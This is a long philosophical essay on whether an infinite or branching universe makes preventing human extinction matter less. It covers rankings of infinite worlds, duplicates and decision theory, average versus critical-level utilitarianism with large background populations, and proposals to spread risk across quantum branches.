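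Knobe and colleagues themselves write that a person who believes in modal realism cannot coherently say that reality as a whole would have been better if she had acted differently, whereas a person who believes in infinite space can, as long as "better" does not mean a larger total. They imagine someone who donates to the Audubon Society, a bird conservation charity, to increase the total number of goldfinches. If there are already infinitely many goldfinches, she can't. But she might decide that she really wanted to add some goldfinches without taking any away, which her donation still does.

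Pruss (2021) claims that theories of a quantum multiverse "undercut half of ethics", just as modal realism does. In his view, total reality is the same whatever we do, and preventing an evil only changes which branch we inhabit. This leaves only the part of ethics concerned with how a person ought to act regardless of the overall outcome. But the pandemic researcher's programme lowers the weight of the coming branches that end in extinction, so Pruss needs a reason to ignore weights. He might say that the quantum state already fixes all the weights, including the weight of the branches where she launches her programme. However, the past would also fix everything in a single world governed by Newton's laws, and few people think that would make preventing a disaster pointless.

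### Ranking infinite worlds

Knutzen's argument moves from the claim that the overall pattern stays the same to the claim that the world is no better. Whether that follows depends on how we compare infinite worlds. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, start from a principle that almost every proposal in the field implies. Take each location, which could be a person or a place, and subtract its value in one world from its value in the other. If the differences add up to a positive number, whatever order we add them in, the first world is better. They illustrate it with an example like this one:

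| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Everyone after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| World B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A minus B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both worlds contain infinite value, so we cannot rank them by their totals. But the differences between them add up to 1, so World A is better. The same method applies to helping Ayumi. If helping her raises her welfare by 5 and lowers yours by 1, the differences add up to 4, because no one else's welfare changes.

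Tarsney and Wilkinson extend the principle to uncertain outcomes. For each location, they compare the probability of each level of value under the two options, and anything equally probable under both cancels out. When we compare lowering the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19% with doing nothing, the infinite background cancels out, leaving a difference of 0.01V. They conclude that if we can predictably affect only a finite part of an infinite universe, we can reason as if the rest did not exist.

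Under a rival principle, which seems close to the thought behind *Every History*, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of locations at each level of value, no matter which locations these are. The world where you help and the world where you refuse both contain infinitely many Ayumis who get help and infinitely many who don't, so the principle makes them equally good. Suppose there is one person for each whole number, negative as well as positive, and each person's welfare equals her number. If everyone gains one unit, there is still exactly one person at each level. The rival principle therefore implies that the worlds before and after the gain are equally good, although everyone is better off afterwards. Nearly all the proposals that Tarsney and Wilkinson survey avoid this result by rejecting the rival principle.

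Giving it up need not mean favouring people who live near us. Most theorists can still hold that swapping the welfare of any finite number of people leaves a world exactly as good as it was, and this weaker rule is enough to rule out such favouritism.

Knutzen knows about this work and assumes, for the sake of argument, that some such method succeeds. He says that it leaves his question unanswered, because an impartial observer still has no reason to care which history we are in. That's true, but she doesn't need one, because she can care about this Ayumi exactly as much as she cares about each of the others. If you refuse, this Ayumi goes without help, and none of the others gets any more help as a result. "Self-locating" isn't the right word here, because refusing doesn't make you change places with a duplicate who helps.

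Knutzen's argument counts against people who value the pattern itself, such as the proportion of civilisations that flourish, but not against those who compare worlds location by location and add up the differences.

*Eternal Futures and Finite Agency* makes a different objection to Tarsney and Wilkinson. It questions whether any part of the universe is "affectable" if the past, present and future are equally real, as many philosophers believe. But a future that already exists can still depend on what we do now, just as the past, which nobody can change either, depended on what people did at the time.

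A more serious difficulty arises if we can affect infinitely many locations. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that we can't, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. They reason that nothing travels faster than light and that a finite volume can hold only finite information. They calculate that the part of space humanity could reach within 100,000 years could store at most about 10¹³⁴ bits.

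Tarsney and Wilkinson agree that this is roughly our situation, but they give the alternatives a nonzero probability. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or to run infinitely many computations in a finite time. Making humanity more likely to survive this century therefore also makes it more likely that infinitely many people will eventually exist. So the hard cases may arise in the pandemic researcher's decisions, though people can ignore them in everyday choices such as what to eat for breakfast.

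Some of these cases have clear answers. If everyone in the infinite future population would have a good life, raising the probability of that future from 50% to 51% is an infinitely large improvement. But suppose the population would contain infinitely many good lives, each worth 1, and infinitely many bad ones, each worth −1. The differences then have no definite sum, because the running total can go up or down depending on the order in which we count people, as with Guth's odd and even numbers.

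The same problem affects attempts to improve the institutions of the far future. Suppose one set of norms would give people welfare of 2 and 6 alternately, and another would give them 3 and 4. Moving from the second to the first takes 1 unit from half of the people and gives 2 units to the other half. In a finite population, this would be a gain on an additive view. In an infinite one, the simple principle does not rank the two outcomes. Stronger principles that also use people's positions in space and time might settle some of these cases, but a mathematical result limits them all. If a ranking counts a world as better when everyone in it is better off, and is indifferent to swaps among finitely many people, it must either leave some pairs of worlds unranked or be impossible to write down explicitly.

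Tarsney and Wilkinson call their findings "mixed and uncertain". If we can compare our options, the additive case for working on the long-term future still holds, and infinite stakes probably strengthen it. If many of our options are incomparable, we would have good reason to give up the additive view. Tarsney and Wilkinson still find that view more plausible than the alternatives they consider, such as giving less weight to later lives just because they come later. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, is more pessimistic. He argues that infinities "puncture the dream" of a simple utilitarianism and draw attention away from the finite effects that the usual case for longtermism relies on.

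The speculative cases therefore remain unsolved for the researcher. In the ordinary case, her programme affects only a finite part of the universe, and it keeps its value even if space is infinite.

### Duplicates who choose alike

These comparisons assume that your choice has no bearing on what your duplicates choose. Knobe and colleagues make that assumption openly, in a footnote about a novelist deciding whether to write or watch television this evening. If he writes, most of his duplicates very probably will too. Knobe and colleagues assume that he should ignore this, since he cannot cause his duplicates to write.

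The long dispute about Newcomb's problem bears on whether he should. *Can you control the past?* presents a version with two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Under causal decision theory, only what your choice brings about matters, so you should take both boxes. The opaque box's contents are already fixed, and taking both gets you $1,000 more either way. Under evidential decision theory, what your choice indicates also matters, so you should take only the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000.

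Hill connects this with the drowning children. Lewis favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he could have told Heller that only causal influence matters, and that saving the child therefore makes a difference. Heller's objection to modal realism has more force for someone who takes one box. In infinite space, the analogous objection has less force for a one-boxer, because duplicates with the same thoughts and habits will mostly do what you do, whereas Lewis's counterparts do the opposite.

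Suppose the pandemic researcher doesn't know how her duplicates will decide. Either 90% of them will launch the programme or 10% will, and she considers these equally likely. Her decision is a sample from the group. If she launches the programme, the 90% hypothesis becomes nine times as likely as the other, and she should expect 82% of her duplicates to do the same. If she doesn't, she should expect only 18% to launch it. Since the programme raises a civilisation's chance of survival from 98.0% to 98.1%, the expected share of survivors is 98.082% in the first case and 98.018% in the second. *Every History* says we cannot make such a difference to the pattern of the universe as a whole.

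Knutzen says that the deep laws of physics explain the ratio of helpers to refusers. They do, but they produce that ratio through the reasoning of the people who choose, and your reasoning is an example of that reasoning. This is hard to see in his example because he tells us in advance that the ratio is two thirds. If you already know the ratio, your choice gives you no further evidence about it.

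Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has proposed updateless decision theory, in which your choice does more than indicate what others do. A person thinks of herself as a decision procedure that runs in many places at once, and her choice settles what the procedure does in all of them. She therefore asks what it should do everywhere it runs, without first narrowing her attention to the place where she seems to be. A duplicate who refuses to help because of a random slip in the brain is not an exception, because the procedure did not produce the refusal. Nick Tarleton applied this idea to extinction in an online discussion, after someone said that saving eight billion people out of infinitely many seemed much less important than saving the last eight billion. He replied that you are an equivalence class, meaning the whole set of people who decide as you do, and that together you save eight billion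 people in each of infinitely many worlds.

On both theories, then, a big world raises the stakes of her decision. But it raises them by the same factor for her other options, so the better project is still the better one, just as it was when the weights of branches shrank. (How she should treat agents elsewhere who reason differently from her, or want different things, is a separate question about cooperation.)

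If we have infinitely many duplicates, the difficulties about infinite effects return. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that if the correct decision theory is not causal, our choices change the prospects of infinitely many distant locations, even if we can physically reach only finitely many. We can still compare a project with doing nothing if it improves the prospects at every location in the same way, but we may not be able to if it makes things better in infinitely many places and worse in infinitely many others.

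### Betting on a small world

Another reply is open to someone who finds *Every History* convincing and takes it to mean that nothing she does matters in a big universe. She cannot be certain that the universe is infinite. If her choices matter only in a small universe, where ours is the only civilisation like ours, she loses nothing by acting as though she lives in one.

Suppose she gives a small world a probability of 10%. Lowering the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19% would gain 0.01V in a small world and nothing in a big one, so its expected gain is 0.001V. The rival project, which makes every surviving future 1% better, would gain 0.008V in a small world, so its expected gain is 0.0008V. The ranking is the same as if she were sure the world was small. But she must compare the differences her options make under each hypothesis, not the total value of the universe. If she averaged over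 totals, the infinite value of the big world would give every option the same infinite expected value.

The bet is a sound answer to paralysis, but it can conflict with the reply about duplicates. Suppose, for illustration, that the physical theory implying an infinite universe also implies that a certain kind of experiment could destroy the Earth. The researcher can afford either her pandemic programme or a safeguard for the experiment. The pandemic programme would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points whichever theory is true. The safeguard would lower it by 0.5 points in a big world but would be useless in a small one. How confident in the big world must she be before the safeguard is the better choice?

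| How she counts the big world | The safeguard is better if her probability for a big world is |
|---|---|
| Nothing matters there | never high enough, short of certainty |
| Only the effects on her own civilisation matter | above 20% |
| 1,000 duplicates choose as she does | above about 0.025% |
| Infinitely many duplicates choose as she does | anything above zero |

If she bets on the small world, she chooses the pandemic programme even when she is 99% sure that the world is big. If she counts 1,000 duplicates, she chooses the safeguard even when she is 99% sure that the world is small. Combining the two replies does not produce a compromise either. If she has infinitely many duplicates, even a 1% probability that their choices count outweighs everything else when she multiplies it by the stakes. Tarsney and Wilkinson observe that any credence at all in a non-causal theory might have this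 effect, if we treat uncertainty about decision theory like uncertainty about facts.

The duplicates dominate only because she adds up the good they do. Dai also suggested that probabilities might represent how much we care about each possible world, with the total adding up to one. Suppose the researcher gives each possible universe a fixed amount of concern, in proportion to how likely she finds it, and divides that amount equally among the civilisations there. If one civilisation in a million in the big world is a duplicate of ours, even the combined choice of all the duplicates affects only a millionth of what she cares about there. The safeguard would then be the better choice only if she were more than 99.999% sure that the world was big, so in practice this approach amounts to betting on the small world.

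The middle row of the table avoids both extremes. It follows from causal decision theory together with the method of adding up differences, and it makes the decision depend on how likely she thinks each kind of universe is. She can make most real choices without settling any of this, because pathogens behave the same way in small and big worlds.

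## The view that survival elsewhere makes extinction here less bad

On an additive view, the background population doesn't affect any comparison. But many people fear extinction because they think it would end something irreplaceable, not because they are adding up lives. If humanity goes on elsewhere, that thing would not end, so they may conclude that extinction here would still be a disaster, but a smaller one than they had thought.

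Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, explains why extinction seems worse than the deaths it involves. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. Extinction differs in that nobody outlives those who die. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes "further-loss views", which count the lack of survivors as an additional loss, from "equivalence views", on which extinction is only as bad as the process of dying out. On an equivalence view, there is no additional loss for survivors elsewhere to remove.

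Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and cause psychological trauma. She judges these reasons by contractualism, which ties the wrongness of an act to the objections that individuals could raise to it. She accepts only the reasons based on pain or death and on trauma. On her view, extinction here would be just as wrong in a big world, since people here could object just as strongly to being killed if their duplicates survived. What exists elsewhere could weaken only the two reasons she rejects, the missing births and the loss of rational life and civilisation.

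### The last fifty pandas

Nick Tarleton was answering a remark by the writer Scott Alexander about saving the last eight billion people. Alexander compared people with pandas. He would give far more to save the last fifty pandas than to save fifty when another 99,950 would survive anyway, because the first also saves the species. He cares more about humans for their own sake than about pandas, so he values human lives more nearly in proportion to their number. But he still thought that saving the last eight billion people mattered more than saving eight billion out of infinitely many.

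Suppose that, ignoring future generations, each of eight billion present lives is worth 1 and the existence of humanity is worth another 24 billion. If we are alone, extinction would be a loss of 32 billion, and the pandemic researcher's programme, which lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, is worth 32 million. If humans survive elsewhere whatever we do, extinction here would be a loss of 8 billion, and the programme is worth 8 million, the number of present people it would save in expectation. A famine programme certain to save 20 million people would then be the better choice, but it would be the worse one if we were alone.

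When Tarleton raised the point about duplicates who decide alike, Alexander answered that other humans would still survive no matter what he did. He is right that duplicates don't make up for the missing 24 billion. They multiply the number of lives each programme saves, but humanity exists either way, unless the researcher's choice determines the fate of every human civilisation.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead devised a case that makes this reasoning look strange. World leaders decide to pay for a system to deflect asteroids, mainly for the sake of future generations. Then scientists discover that life on Earth was planted by people who now live in an inaccessible region of spacetime, and that long ago a great many of these people had wonderful lives. The leaders conclude that the universe has already contained a lot of value, so the system matters much less than they thought. Most of us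 would think this a poor reason to spend less on asteroid defence. Alexander could reply that the system is still worth building for the people it protects, and that the leaders have lost only a reason that rested on a factual mistake. But this reply doesn't help someone who thinks that future lives count for less because other people have already lived well.

### People who will be born anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, drew a different conclusion in a 2008 essay. He wrote that since coming to believe in a big world, he had become less interested in creating many people and more interested in the welfare of people already alive.

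We might want to create a person for her own sake if she would otherwise never exist anywhere. But in a large enough universe, every baby who could plausibly exist is born somewhere, and our decisions affect only the kind of region where such babies are mostly born. Yudkowsky therefore cared about the proportion of lives that go well. Suppose 999 babies are born in happy regions for every one born in an unhappy region. If the happy regions had ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life, the proportion born in happy regions would rise from 99.9% to 99.99%, but these babies would be only slightly happy. Yudkowsky thought this would be a bad exchange.

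In the essay, Yudkowsky argues that once someone has been born in our region, our region is responsible for giving her a good future, and that killing her would only shorten her life, not return her to the rest of the universe. On this reasoning, extinction remains terrible because it would kill everyone alive. But it matters less that a vast number of people would never be born here, and Bostrom's calculation of astronomical waste depends almost entirely on those people.

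Yudkowsky said he was not sure his conclusion made sense, and readers found weaknesses in it. One asked how anything we do could matter if every possible mind exists anyway and existence is all that counts. Yudkowsky answered that we might be able to change how much of a mind exists, or how much of its future goes well. The economist Robin Hanson replied that if we can change how much of a mind exists, we can also want more minds to exist to a greater degree, which gives us a reason to create people after all. Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that a baby born in another region is the same person as the baby who would have been born here. If they are two different people, the one who would have been born here never exists.

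He then gave another reason, which was that he values new people for the variety they add, and each one adds less when there are already so many. Hanson suspected a bias towards the familiar, because people regard a world with 1% of our population as a horror but one with 100 times our population as only a small gain, and they react the same way to changes in lifespan and living standards.

### Humanity as an end in itself

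In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts the aim of maximising the number of happy lives with humanity's final value (its value for its own sake), which is the reason Knutzen took from him. As Mogensen explains, Frick bases this value on humanity's unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. Most people want humanity to continue indefinitely but do not want the population at any one time to be as large as possible, and Frick's account fits this attitude.

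Whether survivors elsewhere satisfy this value depends on what humanity is. *‘Humanity’* notes that Frick leaves open what humanity's survival consists in, and that people seem to think of humanity as something like a corporate body, distinct from its members. If humanity is a kind of being, extinction here would not destroy its value in a big world, because duplicates elsewhere have the same capacities. If humanity is a particular community with its own history, a duplicate cannot replace it, just as an identical house in another country cannot replace a family's home. Knutzen needs this second reading to claim that Frick's reasons still apply in an infinite universe.

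The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a similar attitude, which he called conservatism. He argued that we should be biased towards keeping a valuable thing even if we could replace it with something more valuable. Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial, arising from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations. Distant survivors would not continue those projects. For example, your orchard would stay half planted even if a duplicate of you finished planting a duplicate of it.

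People in a distant region only resemble us, whereas people in other branches that descend from our present share our actual past. People in those branches would have as good a claim as anyone to be continuing this particular humanity. Their survival, unlike survival in other regions, could therefore satisfy someone who wants our own community to survive and does not care in how much of the quantum state it does so. If she does care how much, it is still better for her if the branches where we survive have a total weight of 0.981 rather than 0.980.

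On either reading, the loss of humanity's final value would be in addition to the harm to the people who would die. Even if duplicates elsewhere preserved that value completely, killing eight billion people would be just as bad for those people.

### Variety and numbers

A big world satisfies the desire for variety much more fully. Mogensen describes the philosopher Thomas Hurka's principle that the first instance of an achievement, such as climbing a certain mountain or proving a certain theorem, has the most value. Repetitions are worth less and less, and eventually nothing. In an infinite universe, our future music and mathematics would only repeat what others have done, so on this principle losing them would not make the world worse. Derek Parfit suggested that the highest achievements matter most and that humanity would produce them in future centuries. If so, the achievements that matter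 most will occur elsewhere in an infinite universe even if we die out.

But the same reasoning makes our past achievements worthless too. Few people who admire a symphony would admire it less on learning that a duplicate orchestra had played it beyond the observable universe, which suggests that they never valued variety across the whole universe in this way. Variety also has no bearing on the harm of killing eight billion people, which would be just as bad if all the victims had led unoriginal lives.

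A person might also think that each good life adds less value when many others already exist. Suppose, for example, that the value of a universe rises by 1 each time the number of good lives in it grows tenfold. If we are alone, 10⁹ lives are worth 9 and 10¹⁰ lives are worth 10, so the larger population is only slightly better. If there are also 10¹² good lives elsewhere, worth 12 without us, our 10⁹ lives would add 0.00043, and 10¹⁰ lives would add 0.0043.

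If each additional life adds less value than the one before, survivors elsewhere make our extinction much less bad in absolute terms. They also make the deaths of people alive today less bad, if we value years of life in the same way, because those years are also small additions to a very large total. However, when the population elsewhere is large enough, our choices change the total only slightly, so each life we add is worth nearly the same as the last. Adding ten times as many people is then worth almost ten times as much, which removes most of the original reason for caring less about large numbers.

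### How averages turn into sums

Survival elsewhere also makes extinction here less bad under average utilitarianism, which ranks universes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Survivors elsewhere don't guarantee a high average, but they reduce the effect that anything we do has on it, including the effect of cutting eight billion lives short.

Suppose humanity could have either a small future of 10⁹ lives at welfare 3 or a large one of 10¹⁰ lives at welfare 2. If nobody else exists, the averages are 3 and 2, so the small future is better. Now add a background population of 10¹² lives at welfare 1. With the small future, total welfare is 1.003 × 10¹² across 1.001 × 10¹² people, an average of about 1.0020. With the large future, it is 1.02 × 10¹² across 1.01 × 10¹² people, an average of about 1.0099. The large future is now better, although everyone in it is worse off than the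 people in the small one.

To see why, suppose the background contains Z lives with an average welfare of c. Adding n lives at welfare w raises the average by n(w − c)/(Z + n). If Z is much larger than n, the denominator is approximately Z, which is the same for every option, so the options rank in order of n(w − c). This is 2 × 10⁹ for the small future and 10¹⁰ for the large one.

The quantity n(w − c) is the sum, over n lives, of the amount by which each life's welfare exceeds c. Philosophers call this view critical-level utilitarianism, and c is the critical level. Here c is the background average, so the view matches total utilitarianism only if that average is zero.

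Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove this convergence for average utilitarianism and many related views. They acknowledge that Carl Shulman had sketched a similar argument ten years earlier. They also show how large the background must be for average utilitarianism. In this example, the large future becomes better once the background exceeds 1.25 billion lives, an eighth of the large future's population.

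| Background lives at welfare 1 | Average with the small future | Average with the large future |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| 10⁹ | 2 | 1.91 |
| 1.25 × 10⁹ | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1.18 | 1.50 |
| 10¹² | 1.0020 | 1.0099 |

Tarsney and Thomas apply the result to the choice between preventing catastrophe and helping people alive now. They assume that there are 10¹⁰ present people at welfare 1, that catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening, and that there will be 10¹⁷ future people at welfare 2 if it doesn't. The background has an average welfare of zero. At the exchange rates they calculate, lowering the chance of catastrophe by one in a hundred million would be worth giving up the following amounts of the present generation's welfare.

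| View and background | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|
| Average view, no background | 0.000002% |
| Average view, 10¹³ lives | 0.004% |
| Average view, 10²⁰ lives | 20% |
| Critical-level view, any background | 20% |

So someone who holds the average view should give preventing extinction a higher priority, compared with helping people today, when she learns that the universe contains a huge background population. This is the opposite of what the panda comparison suggests. Alexander's own view also becomes additive in a big world. If humanity exists elsewhere whatever we do, the additional value of its existence is the same under every option, so we only have to compare the lives. Whether preventing extinction is still the top priority then depends on how much future lives count.

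### How large the background is

None of this requires infinite space, because our own past contains a large background population. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth died each year, which makes at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. Counting all vertebrates over the past 500 million years raises the estimate to at least 5 × 10²⁰.

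Perhaps a mouse should count for less than a person. If each mammal counts for a fiftieth as much as a person, as the philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests for mice, the total falls to about 10¹⁶. Adjusting for lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex gives about 10¹³, still a thousand times the number of people alive today.

These numbers are small compared with the populations of some possible futures, such as the 10⁵² lives Bostrom estimates for an interstellar civilisation. But the universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if civilisations arise in many places, at least 99% of them are outside that part. Their inhabitants might outnumber even Bostrom's 10⁵² lives. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about this than about the estimates of past animals, since nobody has found life elsewhere.

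If the background is infinite, it seems natural to apply the critical-level view directly, as Tarsney and Thomas suggest, but they admit that it is unclear how to define the average welfare of infinitely many people. *Population ethics in an infinite universe* argues for a limiting average over space and time. The fate of one civilisation does not change this average, just as one more helper changed nothing in Knutzen's growing sphere. To reach the additive ranking, we must first compare the options against a finite background and then let that background grow to infinity.

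Uncertainty about the background causes a different problem. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* describes an average utilitarian who thinks there is a 1% chance that the universe will only ever contain 10²⁰ beings with welfare and a 99% chance that it will contain 10⁵⁰. A given improvement raises the average 10³⁰ times as much in the smaller universe. Even given its low probability, the smaller universe matters 10²⁸ times as much to her decision, so she should plan almost entirely for that case.

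An average utilitarian therefore has reason to act as though the world is small, as some readers of *Every History* might. She would disregard distant civilisations but still count Earth's past animals, since there is little doubt that they existed. In an extreme case, she would disregard even the animals. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that hers is the only mind that exists, she should choose one unit of welfare for herself over a thousand units for each of a thousand other people. Few people would accept that, which is a serious objection to maximising the expected average.

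### Stakes and rankings

The Tarsney-Thomas result concerns how options compare with one another, so the stakes can still shrink as the background population grows. Suppose the researcher has promised to spend the year caring for her father, and she values keeping the promise as much as raising the average welfare of the universe by 0.001. With a background of 10¹² lives at welfare 1, securing the large future raises the average by 0.0099, so she should break the promise. With 10¹⁵ such lives, it raises the average by only about 0.00001, so she should keep the promise. She prefers the large future to the small one in both cases.

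So the claim that extinction here is less bad can be true for someone who cares about other things as well as the average. Shulman noted that the effect depends on how that person compares moral theories. If they treat the comparison as a negotiation between each theory's advocates, the background might even make average utilitarians press harder for the long-term future, because nothing else could do as much good by their standards. But before learning about the background, average utilitarians might have agreed to give way to other concerns in a big world in return for more influence in a small one.

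### Which views escape

The result covers average utilitarianism and the "variable value" views, which resemble total utilitarianism when few people exist and average utilitarianism when many do. With a large background population, all of these converge with critical-level utilitarianism. Many egalitarian views subtract a penalty for inequality from total or average welfare. With a large background population, they converge with prioritarian views, which are additive but give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

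One exception is geometric rank-discounting, which ranks everyone from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person before. If the background contains a vast number of people at welfare 100, adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 ranks above everyone in the background and so gets almost no weight. The view also has the implication, which Tarsney and Thomas call "crazy", that adding one excellent life, just below the best in the background, can be so bad that no number of even better lives would make up for it.

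Supporters of the average view could also avoid this problem by averaging only over lives that we can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that people who average this way can work against each other even when they have the same aim and the same information. Suppose Ann can create either one person at welfare 0, whose life will be over by the time Ben chooses, or one person at −1, whose life will still lie ahead. Ben will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

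If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that life and creates the one person at 6, so the average is 3 by Ann's count. If she creates the person at −1, Ben has to count that life, so he gets a higher average by creating the three people at 5, and the average is 3.5 by both their counts. Ann therefore creates the person at −1, although both she and Ben would prefer the person at 0 followed by three at 5. Some future lives would also belong to the background, since most of our choices have little effect on how many wild animals there will be over the next century or how well they will live.

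Another option is to add up the average welfare of each generation. The long-dead animals then no longer affect the value of a new life. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears reply in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that this value still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant. For example, any people on distant planets who belong to our generation still affect its average.

### Futures below the background average

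The argument so far assumes that people in our future are better off than the background average. If they are worse off, w − c is negative and each additional life lowers the average. Suppose our future would contain 10¹⁷ lives at welfare 2, in a universe where distant civilisations have raised the average to 2.1. That future would contribute −10¹⁶. A catastrophe that prevented it by killing eight billion people, and reduced the welfare of each by half a unit, would do only 4 × 10⁹ units of harm. A strict average utilitarian would have to consider this an improvement, even though everyone who died would have had a good life.

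Whether our future could fall below the average depends on what makes up the background population, and Tarsney and Thomas consider two possibilities. If it is mostly small animals, with short lives and high infant mortality, the average is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative, so a decent human future would easily exceed it. If it is mostly advanced civilisations, the average could be very high, very low or anything in between. Discovering that humanity flourishes elsewhere could therefore make our survival a loss on the average view, not just make our extinction less of one. If the background consists mostly of civilisations like ours that survived, our own future would probably be close to the average and add very little in either direction.

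A negative background average is at least as much of a problem for the average view, which then implies that it can be good to create people whose lives are worse than nothing. Parfit imagined a hell where most people have such lives and tyrants truthfully promise that any children will suffer slightly less than their parents. These children would raise the average, so the average view implies that people should have them.

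Mogensen and colleagues tested how widely people share Parfit's reaction. When they asked about the idea in the abstract, the mean rating was 3.31 on a scale where 1 meant very bad and 4 meant neither good nor bad. But when participants compared concrete populations, they tended to judge it good to add unhappy people who raised the average. Most population ethicists agree with Parfit that this implication is extremely implausible.

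The average view gives strange results even when the background average is positive. If it is 5, adding ten people at −1 contributes −60, while adding a hundred people at 4 contributes −100, so creating the ten miserable people is better than creating the hundred happy ones. If the average is zero, 10¹² lives at 0.2 are better than 10¹⁰ lives at 10, because they contribute 2 × 10¹¹ instead of 10¹¹. Many people adopt the average view to avoid this preference for a huge population of barely good lives over a smaller flourishing one.

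If the pandemic researcher still accepts the average view, she needs to estimate how well distant beings live before she can say whether saving humanity would make the universe better or worse. She has a reason to continue her programme that does not depend on that estimate if she gives independent weight to the eight billion people who would die.

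## Spreading risk across branches

Someone who values the existence of humanity, and not only the number of people who live, may prefer that humanity certainly survive in half of the branches rather than have an even chance of surviving in all or none. To bring this about, the forecaster Nuño Sempere proposed on his blog, *Measure is unceasing* (2022), that we settle some large decisions with a quantum random number generator, so that different branches take different paths and face different dangers.

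Such generators are easy to use. Carroll describes a phone app called Universe Splitter in Lit Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act*, an extract from his 2019 book. The user types in two options, and the app sends a signal to a laboratory in Switzerland, where a photon meets a partly silvered mirror. The phone shows one option if the photon passes through and the other if it bounces off. On the many-worlds interpretation, both happen, so a user who always obeys the phone takes the better option in at least one branch.

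Sempere starts with a 50% risk of extinction that applies to all branches together, so either all of them survive or none does. Suppose a quantum choice sends half of the branches down another path, where the risk is also 50% but independent of the first. The chance that both halves die out is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so the chance that at least one half survives rises from 50% to 75%. Ten independent paths would raise it to 99.9%. Partial independence also helps. With two halves whose fates have a correlation of 0.6, the chance that at least one survives is 60%.

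Using a quantum device to make a decision spreads risk across branches only if the decision is large enough to change which dangers arise. If a photon determines the colour of a house, the branches differ, but the same asteroid, pandemic or AI system arrives in all of them. Sempere suspected that the decision would have to be very large. He thought that shutting down OpenAI might be enough but did not seem achievable. He suggested that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy could let a quantum device decide whether to invest in OpenAI. If a catastrophe were approaching and two incompatible plans looked about equally good, a device could also choose between them.

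Sempere also considered spreading randomness widely and hoping that some of it mattered, which might protect us even from man-made risks that nobody has thought of. For example, Elon Musk asked his Twitter followers whether to sell $10 billion of stock, and could have used a quantum device to decide instead. The website random.org could generate its random numbers from quantum events. Cryptocurrency contracts could also use quantum randomness, for instance in lotteries where every player is sure to win in some branch. Sempere guessed that projects like these might need less than $10 million to start.

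He acknowledged that randomising is inconvenient, that it makes our decisions worse on average when we know which option is best, and that it achieves nothing if the many-worlds interpretation is false. Sempere thought the interpretation was correct and was willing to see some money lost on speculative projects, but he wanted a better estimate of the benefit to weigh against these drawbacks.

### A mixed result

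A reader replied that splitting cannot raise the expected value of the future or lower the overall chance of catastrophe. It only replaces uncertainty about whether things will go well with more certainty that they will go well in some branches and badly in others.

In the reader's example, we must decide whether to speed up AI research in the United States. One choice is safe and the other has a 98% chance of ending in catastrophe, but we have no idea which is which. We could toss an ordinary coin, which we assume for now lands the same way in every branch, or a quantum coin, which leads half of the branches to each choice. If we treat the 98% as a single risk that all the branches on the dangerous path share, the results are as follows.

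| | Ordinary coin | Quantum coin |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of branches that survive | 51% | 51% |
| Chance that at least 40% of branches survive | 51% | 100% |
| Chance that at least 40% of branches suffer a catastrophe | 49% | 98% |

(The reader's own figures are slightly off: 50% instead of 51% in the second row, and 48% and 99% in the third.)

The quantum coin guarantees survivors, but it also doubles the chance that a catastrophe happens somewhere. Sempere's two independent paths also raise the chance that at least one half dies out, from 50% to 75%. Anyone who thinks humanity's survival somewhere is good in itself has to explain why its extinction somewhere is not equally bad in itself.

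One reader compared splitting risk across branches to putting $50 on red and $50 on black at roulette instead of $100 on red, but granted that it might appeal to someone who values a thing's mere existence, as a person might think a perfect copy of the Mona Lisa worth less than the original. Sempere preferred to imagine the people in danger as his own family. He would want as many of them as possible to live, but would also care a little that at least one did. Another reader had no such intuition about branches.

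A third reader imagined that humanity needs 500 units of research progress to survive and expects only 100. A 1% chance of 501 units is better than a certainty of 409, so more randomness would help. The argument is correct, but the gain comes from gambling and would be just as large in a single world, where a risky research plan could provide it without any quantum device.

Spreading risk across branches could raise expected value if survivors in one branch could help people in another. *Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* describes ten identical universes, each with a trolley about to run you over. Button A has a 10% chance of stopping the trolley in all ten universes and otherwise does nothing. Button B uses a quantum device and is certain to stop the trolley in exactly one. Each button saves one life on average. Now suppose you are a surgeon and there is a probability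 p that people can travel between universes. After pressing B, your surviving self could then revive your copies in the other nine, so B saves 1 + 9p lives on average. The essay applies the same reasoning to extinction, with survivors repopulating the empty universes.

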